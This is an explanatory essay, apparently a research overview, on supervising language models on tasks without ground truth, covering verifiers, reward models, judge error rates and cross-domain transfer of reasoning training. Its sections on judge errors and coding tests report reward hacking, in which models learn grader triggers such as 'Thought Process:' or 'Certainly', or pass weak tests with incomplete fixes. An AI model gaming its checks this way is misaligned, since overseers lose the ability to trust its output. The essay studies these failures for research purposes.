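# Supervising AI on tasks that have no ground truth or automatic verifier

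## What makes a task hard to verify?

Developers train a language model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This works very well when a computer program can work out the score, for example by checking a sum against an answer key or running tests on a piece of code. Much of the work people want from AI, such as writing a strategy memo, choosing between two research projects or giving moral advice, can't be scored this way. Supervising AI on these tasks means finding some other signal for the model to learn from.

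### Where the score comes from

The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the model's output y on a task x. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training discussed here, changes the model to raise the average reward over many tasks and attempts. The quality of y affects training only through r, so if r overrates some kind of bad answer, training pushes the model towards it.

So it matters how closely the reward follows the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the true quality of the output, whether or not anyone has access to it. Jan Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual situation as one in which the ground truth is "out there somewhere" and developers have to build proxies for it. (Leike worked on this problem at OpenAI and later at Anthropic.)

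The cleanest proxy is a verifier, an automatic procedure that decides whether an output is correct, such as an answer match, a test suite or a proof checker. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a verifier's output as its reward. But a verifier can check less than one would like. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that a model can reason wrongly and still reach the right final answer, which an answer match can't detect.

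Where no verifier exists, developers have mostly turned to human preference feedback, in which people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. Asking a person about every answer in training would take far too long, so developers use the collected choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would prefer and supplies the reward. People only have to recognise a good answer, not write one. Leike (2023) predicted in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that this approach would start to fail at some point, because models keep taking on harder tasks while the difficulty of what people can reliably judge stays the same.

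A language model can also do the scoring directly. *Variation in Verification* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a grader model reads the problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Graders are fast and cheap to run, but their verdicts are fallible judgments, so it helps to reserve the word "verifier" for procedures like proof checkers, although many papers use it for both.

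### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

How much we can trust a reward depends on the task. Leike's 2024 post *Crisp and fuzzy tasks* places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. The 2026 paper's examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. The paper's examples are identifying the objects in a picture and deciding what a research paper implies.

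Nobody can write down an exact rule for what counts as a bus, yet almost anyone can spot one in a photograph. So a vague criterion can still produce dependable answers. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge well from fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. They call the second kind hard to supervise.

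"Systematically" is the key word in that definition. Suppose 25 people vote independently on whether an answer is good, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority is then right about 85 percent of the time, and with 101 voters about 98 percent, so the only cost of this kind of noise is paying for more raters. But if something about the task misleads people and each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 15 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 2 percent. Adding raters then makes the training signal more consistent but less accurate.

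Bowkis and colleagues take their evidence for hard-to-supervise tasks from the history of science, though their larger worry is that AI safety research is full of such tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example also shows that the category is awkward to apply. We know the physicists' judgment was off because later experiments supplied the ground truth. When a question is still open, we have to infer that it is hard to supervise from how badly people have done on similar questions.

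### Why the check is missing

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. From these he draws his "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He generalises from experience and does not measure the proportion. His main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, and he notes that a benchmark without a quick, agreed check would struggle to become popular.

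Still, the list describes a good check reasonably well. A task can fall short of it for at least five reasons, and what would help depends on the reason.

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose can be checked, but checking them takes a lot of expert time. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues employed people, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, to mark 200 model-written answers to Olympiad-level problems step by step. The marking, including rounds of review, took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per answer. At that rate, a thousand answers would take one person more than a working year, and training needs far more than a thousand. Wei suggests doing the work in advance, since an answer key or a thorough test suite takes effort once and can then check any number of answers. *benchmarking real work*, a proposal for testing models on everyday software jobs, instead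 relies on engineers who have just finished a job to grade a model's attempt at it, which they can do much faster than someone unfamiliar with the job.

Other tasks are hard to verify because their results take a long time to appear. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it takes years to learn whether the diet benefits a population. Forecasts are a purer case, because the answer will be clear when it comes. Supervisors can wait for the answer or use questions that have already resolved, as long as the model hasn't read the answers, but hiring more graders doesn't help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar approach for research, testing models on finished projects whose results came out after the models' training data ends.

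Waiting doesn't help with economic policy either. A government that raises interest rates sees what happens next, but not the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had it left them alone. Discussing 2023-era hopes for supervising AI, Leike asked whether we have any good system for working out which economic policy is good, and answered "I don't know." Where the same choice comes up many times, a randomised trial can supply the missing comparison. For a one-off decision, the best substitute is probably to judge the reasoning by what the adviser knew at the time. Other outcomes are hard to check because the test itself could do harm. One of Leike's examples is whether a long series of actions by an AI agent harms a person, which nobody wants to find out by letting the agent carry them out.

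Disagreement among experts also makes a task hard to verify. Two referees can read the same paper, accept every number in it, and differ on whether it matters. The voting arithmetic above assumed that everyone was aiming at the same answer, which may not be true here. If the referees are weighing the same evidence differently, structured discussion may bring them closer. Bowkis and colleagues mention the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the others' estimates, and revise their own. If the referees want different things from a paper, averaging their scores gives a number that neither believes. It is then better to keep the spread of opinion, or to decide openly whose opinion counts.

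Finally, some questions may have no factual answer. Economists make a related distinction between verifiable and unverifiable information. Overcoming Bias' blog post *What Info Is Verifiable?* illustrates it with insurance: you can insure yourself against rain tomorrow but not against feeling discouraged tomorrow, because a court can establish only the rain. Discouragement is still a fact, though a private one, and some questions may not have even a private fact behind them. When two well-informed people disagree about a moral dilemma, one of them may be mistaken, or there may be no fact for either to be mistaken about, and philosophers have not settled which. If there is no fact, a panel of judges can't uncover the answer, so developers have to choose a principle or a procedure and defend the choice. It would also no longer make sense to call the task "hard to supervise", because judgments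 about it couldn't be systematically wrong.

Many tasks run into more than one of these obstacles. The table gives the main ones for eight tasks.

| Task | Crisp or fuzzy | Why the check is missing | What could stand in for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, in a language that a program can read | Crisp | It isn't missing | The proof checker |
| Informal proof, in ordinary prose | Mostly crisp | Expensive: an expert must read every step | Grader models, with experts checking a sample |
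| Bug fix | Crisp as far as the tests reach | Expensive: thorough tests take real work | Tests written in advance, plus code review |
| Forecast | Crisp once the date arrives | The result comes late | Past questions whose answers the model hasn't seen |
| Research proposal | Fuzzy, hard to supervise | The result comes late, and nobody runs the rejected proposals | Finished projects with known results |
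| Policy memo | Fuzzy, hard to supervise | The alternative was never tried | Trials where the choice recurs; otherwise review of the reasoning |
| Short story | Fuzzy, easier to supervise | Experts disagree | Preferences of many readers, with the spread kept |
| Moral dilemma | Fuzzy | Experts disagree, and there may be no fact to find | An openly chosen principle or procedure |

Some of these placements are debatable. Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks for which people can give a reliable signal, which is plausible for a clear email but less obviously so for fiction. The placement of the bug fix is also debatable, because wrong code can pass many tests. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 incorrect programs from the contest site Codeforces. The median program passed 17 test cases before failing one. They also favoured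 programs that had passed every test the problem setters wrote and failed only when another programmer found an input that broke them.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Human preference feedback makes sense only if judging an answer is easier than writing it, and hopes of supervising very capable systems depend on the same assumption. Leike presented the assumption as a general principle in a 2023 talk. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they could never build. He expects the principle to hold for academic research too, because if good ideas were no easier to recognise than to have, nobody could pass one on and everyone would have to think of it independently. This argument shows that recognising good ideas is easier on the whole, but many bad ideas could still look good.

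Some tasks are clearly easier to check than to solve. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding one can be very hard, but checking a proposed route only requires following it. In an experiment from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a small language model, Pythia-1B, learned to tell correct cycles from incorrect ones with 99.3 percent accuracy on graphs held back for testing. The same model could not produce a correct cycle for any graph in the training or test sets.

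Language models can find it harder to show that a contest program is wrong than to write a correct one. Sinha and colleagues gave models a problem and a subtly wrong program, and asked for a valid input on which the program gives the wrong output. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting, succeeded for fewer than 9 percent of the programs, though its contest rating implied that it could solve nearly half of the same problems from scratch. Putting a correct solution in the prompt raised the figure only to 9.3 percent. These models date from early 2025 and much stronger ones have followed, so the numbers are out of date. The test was also strict, because Sinha and colleagues had discarded the programs that random inputs could break, and producing a failing input demands more than a verdict of "wrong". But such a verdict is hard to rely on if the grader can't show why, and human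 programmers had found failing inputs under time pressure.

Whether checking an answer seems easier than producing one depends partly on which examples people pick. Computer scientists often use NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most of them believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, but NP problems have quick checks by definition, so the class can't tell us how common quick checks are elsewhere. The number of right answers matters too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that producing an answer gets easier as correct answers become more plentiful, because the producer needs only one of them, while the checker has to judge any answer that is submitted, including borderline ones. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general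 method can decide whether any given program will stop. Plentiful answers don't always make checking hard, though. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is odd.

Much professional work has no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable results. Many different policy memos could be acceptable, for example. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Training makes verification harder because it rewards whatever the checker accepts, so the errors that remain are the ones the checker tends to miss.

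Leike proposes splitting the checker's job in two. Finding a bug in a large code base is hard, but confirming it is much easier once somebody has pointed out the line and the input that triggers it. An AI assistant could find the bugs and leave a person to confirm them. The contest programs fit this well, because the models failed to find the failing inputs, but a computer could confirm one by running the code. The evidence that such help improves human judgment is weaker. In his 2024 talk, Leike described an OpenAI experiment with a critic, a model trained to point out flaws in code. The critic got better at finding bugs that people had planted. The researchers then asked people to tell working solutions from broken ones without running the code. Those who had the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and Leike called the result a "resounding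 'maybe'".

This idea is also easier to apply to code, because a bug either exists or doesn't, and it is easy to demonstrate. A flaw in a research plan may be just as debatable after someone has pointed it out. In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that his team at Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for a good part of 2025. The team didn't know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning, which left its techniques with little to improve.

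## Why does reward from automatic checks not extend to open-ended work?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became popular after DeepSeek described its reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An early version, R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards, such as answer matching, code execution and a check on the output's format. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek kept those rules for the reasoning stage of the full R1 model and added a learned reward model when training moved on to general requests. A single training step helps explain why the rules didn't extend to those requests.

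### One step of training

The model writes several answers to the same task, say eight, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. A method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

normalised score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely in proportion to these scores, with a cap on the size of each step. If only one answer is correct, it scores about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

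If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. RLVR therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes gets right and a check that can detect when it does.

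### What open-ended work lacks

Now suppose the task is to write a memo on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. There is no answer key, and two excellent memos could recommend opposite policies. A memo can also be accurate but unreadable, or clear but politically naive. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, give much the same reasons for why rewards are hard to specify in open-ended work: there is usually no reference answer, and quality has several dimensions that often compete. Developers therefore replace the verifier with a judge, which may be a person, a reward model or a grader model. (RLVR is then the special case of a rubric with one checkable criterion, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards*.)

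The normalisation step causes trouble here because it discards the absolute level of quality. If a judge scores eight poor memos out of 10 each, giving six of them a 2 and two of them a 3, the formula returns +1.73 and −0.58, exactly as it did for two correct answers among eight. The least bad memos therefore get the same push as a correct proof would. Even if the one-point difference was only a quirk of the judge's marking, training makes a full-sized update. Jia and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a model to edit rubrics, and changed the update to learn only from the best-scoring attempts in each group.

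### A judge that is right 95 percent of the time

Even a very good judge gives a poor signal on hard tasks. The table shows what a judge would accept out of 10,000 attempts if it accepted 95 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
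| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but the signal gets worse on harder tasks because there are more wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake. At a 5 percent success rate, all eight answers are wrong in about two thirds of groups. With a perfect verifier, the model would learn nothing from those groups, which is harmless. This judge accepts at least one wrong answer in about a third of them, and if it accepts exactly one, that answer gets the full +2.65.

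The judge's mistakes do less damage than they appear to if they are random, because different wrong answers get through each time and a correct answer is still 19 times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula in which the average gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers is proportional to J, which is 1 minus the sum of the judge's two error rates (accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones). Here J is 0.9. Learning slows as J falls, stops when J is zero, and reverses when J is negative.

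Experiments suggest that training can tolerate a fair number of verifier errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and, with a set probability, flipped the test results for a whole group of answers. With 20 percent of groups flipped, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 the model reached without noise. With 30 percent flipped, it lost about two points, though the uncertainty allows larger losses. Flipping a group exactly reverses its scores, so with 30 percent flipped the average update shrinks to 40 percent of its strength but keeps the right direction. At a given rate, corrupting individual answers did more harm, as did replacing the tests with a weak grader model. The best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader, 0.871 with a 30-billion one and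 0.900 with the real tests, though the researchers ran each grader only once.

The controlled experiments used newly drawn noise each time a problem came up, so they don't cover a judge with persistent blind spots, which a judge of policy memos probably has.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Suppose the 95 percent judge's mistakes follow a pattern. One wrong memo in twenty opens with a confident summary, and the judge accepts all of those and no other wrong memos. Its error rates haven't changed, but a wrong memo with the confident opening now earns the reward every time, while a correct memo earns it only 95 percent of the time. Training will favour the opening over being right, and the opening is also much easier to learn. This is reward hacking, or raising the reward without doing the task better. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues,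 2026) makes the general point that a mis-scored criterion only adds noise when you are evaluating a fixed set of answers, but a systematic scoring error becomes an incentive in training.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. In one study they cover, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean checker. When the checker instead accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage because it earned too little reward. Training can also reinforce a trigger only if the model happens to produce it, so some flaws in a judge may never matter.

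Models also learn to exploit graders' natural flaws. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a grader model that over-rewarded phrases resembling the start of reasoning, and 94 percent of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another grader model, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into blank answers. The problem was subtler with a grader that scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared, so a good part of the gain came from wording. This is worrying for tasks like memo writing, where wording is part of quality and a judge can't ignore it.

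A judge can also get worse during training, because the answers it sees change. One grader in the survey, which worked without reference answers, correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. If it accepts the other 83 percent, J goes negative once it also rejects more than 17 percent of correct answers. On the hardest quarter of problems, it rejected 49 percent of correct answers. The rejection rates for wrong and correct answers may come from different sets of answers, so they don't prove that training would have favored wrong answers. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. By one estimate in the survey, nine leading grader models are equivalent to about two independent votes, because they make the same mistakes.

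In all of these experiments, the researchers could see reward rise while accuracy fell because they had correct answers to compare against. Policy memos can only be checked by another judge, who may share the first one's weaknesses. Anyone would notice blank answers, but a model that had learned to write polished, unsound memos would produce the same rising reward curve as one that was improving.

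### Passing the tests is not the same as writing good code

Even for code, which is supposed to be the easy case, tests check only part of what makes the work good. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. The four that passed needed an average of about 26 more minutes of human work, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. Thin documentation, sloppy formatting and missing tests were about as common in the submissions that passed as in those that failed. The sample is tiny, but if this pattern holds in general, a reward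 based on the tests gives a model almost no incentive to fix these problems.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a larger follow-up, used actual maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, as reviewers. Four of them judged 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests attached. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them, so the human standard is noisy. Even after adjusting for that noise, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Many objections were about code quality, but some changes broke other code or didn't fix the issue. METR doesn't treat this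 as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

Tests also reject good code. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 percent of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark, even though three experts had vetted each problem before it was included. In one case the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless it happens to use that name. A model can still pass such a test if it saw the original fix in its training data, and OpenAI found signs that this had happened.

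OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes; human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks. For training, I expect weak tests to be worse than overly strict ones, which withhold reward from good code and mostly slow learning. Weak tests reward incomplete fixes, so a model can learn to produce them.

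### Borrowing reference answers from other fields

One way to take RLVR beyond mathematics and code is to keep the reference answers but match them less strictly. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, using exam questions from at least 48 college subjects, including medicine, law and economics. Simple rules could check only 45.4 percent of these questions, and 60.3 percent of a separate set of school mathematics problems, because the other reference answers were too loosely worded. So they gave a grader model the question, the reference answer and the last step of the model's answer, and asked it whether the two answers matched. To reduce the compute this takes, they trained a small grader on the verdicts of a much larger one.

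Training with the small grader worked better than training with rule-based rewards. On the college questions, the untrained model scored 15.0 percent, the best rule-trained run 26.3 percent, and the best grader-trained run 31.2 percent. The gap widened as the training data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples. The rule-trained model's score fell from 26.2 to 16.9 percent, while the grader-trained model's rose from 30.8 to 35.0 percent.

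Su and colleagues used the same large model to produce the verdicts that trained the small grader and to mark the final test, so some of the gain may come from fitting that model's tendencies. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which makes this less likely to explain the whole gain, but both models could be wrong in the same cases.

The method also depends on each question having an objective answer that an expert can write down, which is true of an economics exam question but not of the memo on charging drivers. An expert could write a model memo, but a grader would then reward resemblance to it and mark down an equally good memo that reached the opposite conclusion. Because the grader reads only the last step, it would also miss the argument, which holds most of a memo's value.

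Automatic checks can still cover parts of such work. Yu and colleagues, working on questions about images, split each task into separate criteria. If a criterion concerned a specific value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracted the value from the answer and a program compared it with the known one. A grader model judged the other criteria. In the memo, a program could confirm the traffic figures, but a judge would still have to decide whether they support the charge.

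## Does reasoning training in mathematics and code improve judgment elsewhere?

If training on enough checkable tasks also makes a model better at uncheckable ones, developers may not need a way to check its policy memos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this hope in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

Amodei argues by analogy with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As he remembers it, GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from pages all over the internet, and around then models began doing things nobody had trained them to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path. It started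 with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks, and he expects models to generalise better as the range of tasks grows.

Amodei gave a 90 percent chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one fundamental doubt was about tasks that can't be verified, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel objected that this doubt suggests the models don't really generalise, since people get good at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that he was almost sure the models do generalise, because "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". In the bad case he described, models master everything verifiable and only part of the rest. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees, but adds that models do worse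 on kinds of task they weren't trained on.

It is hard to tell from a finished commercial model whether Amodei is right, because developers also train these models directly on human preferences, a kind of subjective reward that he counts among the drivers of progress. Writing, for example, improved while developers were scaling up training on mathematics and code, but models may write well simply because people graded their writing. In that case, good writing is little evidence that skill at proofs carries over. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to run reinforcement learning on checkable tasks alone and then test the model on other tasks.

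### What happened to 18 open models

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this kind in *Breaking Barriers*. They took 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning, 14 of them on mathematics, code or both, and compared each with the model it started from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning (medicine, law, finance, and checking statements against tables).

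On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. The models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, and lost 0.27 on the knowledge benchmarks.

These averages depend heavily on two coding models from the same project, Absolute Zero Reasoner, which gained 30 and 25 points in their own domain. Without them, the average change is about −0.2 points inside the training domains and about −3.7 outside. The gap between inside and outside remains, but the typical model in this sample didn't improve much in either.

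Some of the swings also have little to do with reasoning. The TabFact benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a table supports a statement, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. The larger Absolute Zero model rose from 4.3 percent to 64.7 percent on it, while Skywork-o1-Open, a model trained on mathematics and code, fell from 64.2 percent to 7.1 percent. Scores far below 50 percent almost certainly mean that the marking program couldn't find a usable answer, perhaps because the model had learned to present its answers differently. The −0.27 is therefore an average of large gains and losses that partly reflect answer format.

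### The controlled experiment

The 18 models differed in training data, methods and size, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with the same method and settings. One copy got 40,000 mathematics problems, another got 40,000 coding problems, and the third got 40,000 questions from other subjects, excluding questions that only tested recall of facts.

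None of the three models improved significantly overall outside its own domain. The mathematics model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, although it improved a little on code. The gap widened with more training. After 100 steps the mathematics model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere, and after 1,200 steps it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. A different training algorithm gave similar results, but a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained 1.4 points outside mathematics and 6.5 points in it.

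The scores on the individual knowledge benchmarks, in percent, show where the losses came from.

| Benchmark | Before training | After mathematics | After code | After other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact (tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
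| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

FinBench fell sharply in all three runs, while the other four benchmarks moved by less than five points. This looks to me more like a lack of transfer than general damage.

The last column is the most worrying for open-ended work. That model trained on non-mathematical questions, and its training reward rose by 71 percent, so it learned something. Yet it ended up slightly worse on the knowledge benchmarks overall. If practice on one set of such questions doesn't help with another, the difference between mathematics and law is only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects have no shared method that a model could learn once and reuse.

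### Studies that do find transfer

Other experiments find more transfer, mostly into mathematics. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one of four domains at a time and tested it on all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first and last training step.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
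|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Almost any training improved mathematics scores, but improving logic and puzzle scores took training data from those domains. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on GPQA, a science test, from around 10 percent to 19.6 percent. This nine-point gain is poor evidence that mathematics taught the model to reason about science, because GPQA offers four options per question and guessing would score 25 percent.

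Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar split in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved with training in other domains, but performance on logic, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables barely improved without training data from those domains. Within the domains that benefited, scores rose much more on easy tests than on hard ones, which is discouraging if the goal is to improve hard judgment calls. Compared with training on a mix of difficulties, training only on harder mathematics problems raised scores by 5.9 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, but lowered them by 9.2 points on HumanEval, a set of simple coding tasks.

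In Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues' *Reasoning Gym* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on algorithmic tasks gained 29.1 points on algebra and 22.3 on geometry. But models trained on algebra or games lost about two points on ARC, a test of spotting patterns in grids. Two models trained on the paper's own mathematics tasks were also tested on outside benchmarks. One gained 9.7 points on MATH and the other gained 1.1. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a gain within the margin of error.

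The choice of starting model seems to explain part of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues. Their controlled experiment began with a model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Yang and Cheng's teams began with base models, which have had little practice at answering questions in a set form, so almost any training helps them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, tested both a base model and an instruction-tuned one. After training on mathematics, the base model's score on a set of logic-grid puzzles rose from 0.3 to 21.5 percent, while the instruction-tuned model's score slipped from 31.5 to 29.7 percent. The instruction-tuned model improved on another puzzle set, from 10.1 to 25.0 percent, so the base model's lack of practice doesn't explain all of the transfer.

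Li and colleagues also showed that the wording around a question can greatly affect a model's score. They trained the instruction-following model on puzzles and then tested it on mathematics. It scored 73.2 percent with the prompt template used in training and 1.8 percent with another common template. Researchers studying transfer can mistake a change in format for a change in ability if they don't control for the template.

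### Why some domains gain

There are two main explanations for these patterns, and they make different predictions about judgment.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning mostly draws out skills the model picked up in pretraining. Web text is full of mathematics and code, so almost any practice brings those skills out, while unfamiliar puzzles have to be learned from scratch. This would explain why puzzle training improved mathematics so much. It is also fairly encouraging for improving advice and essays, which are common on the web too. However, it doesn't easily explain why performance in law and medicine didn't improve, unless a 1.5-billion-parameter model is too small to have absorbed those subjects. Neither Cheng's team nor Yang's, which suspects the same thing, measured how much text on each subject was in the models' pretraining data.

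Hu and colleagues think transfer between two tasks depends on whether they need similar steps. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, setting up the problem or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains, where zero means identical. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks. On this view, coding practice should do little to improve a model's judgment of a policy memo, however much text about policy it has read. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the labels record the type of each step and little about its content.

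### Why this doesn't settle the question for larger models

Amodei could accept all of these results. The models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and each trained on one to six domains. By his analogy, they are at the GPT-1 stage, so he would expect them to generalise poorly. Some evidence does favour broader training. Li and colleagues got their best overall average by training on mathematics, code and puzzles together, and Cheng's team found that mixed training matched or beat training on a single domain. But those averages cover only domains included in the training mix, so they don't test his claim about domains outside it.

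Adding training domains can also do harm. Yang and colleagues' model scored 83 percent on mathematics and 41 percent on science when it trained on mathematics before science, but 78 and 25 percent in the opposite order. The researchers noticed the damage to science because they had a science test. If training on a new checkable domain weakened a model's judgment of which research projects are worthwhile, there might be no test to reveal it.

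A more basic limit is that every benchmark in these studies has an answer key. Hu and colleagues call law, medicine and finance "unstructured" because the reasoning is looser, but a program can still check each response against a correct answer. So the studies don't test the kind of judgment that the memo on charging drivers needs. Because small models' gains didn't carry over even to exam-style law questions, transfer to legal advice looks less likely for them, but the studies didn't measure it.

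A better test would be to train copies of a large model on five, twenty and a hundred checkable domains, with no preference training in between, and have experts compare the copies' memos without knowing which copy wrote which. The experts would need to avoid rewarding polish. If Amodei is right, the memos should get better as the number of domains increases.

A reader's comment under Leike's *Alignment is not solved* gives a reason to think that even if reasoning training improves judgment elsewhere, the effect might not last. Mathematicians publish proofs and also explain them in ordinary prose, so models can learn from human writing how checkable work and good explanation go together. Once models do work that no human has done, there will be fewer such examples.

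### Do fuzzy tasks benefit from reasoning at all?

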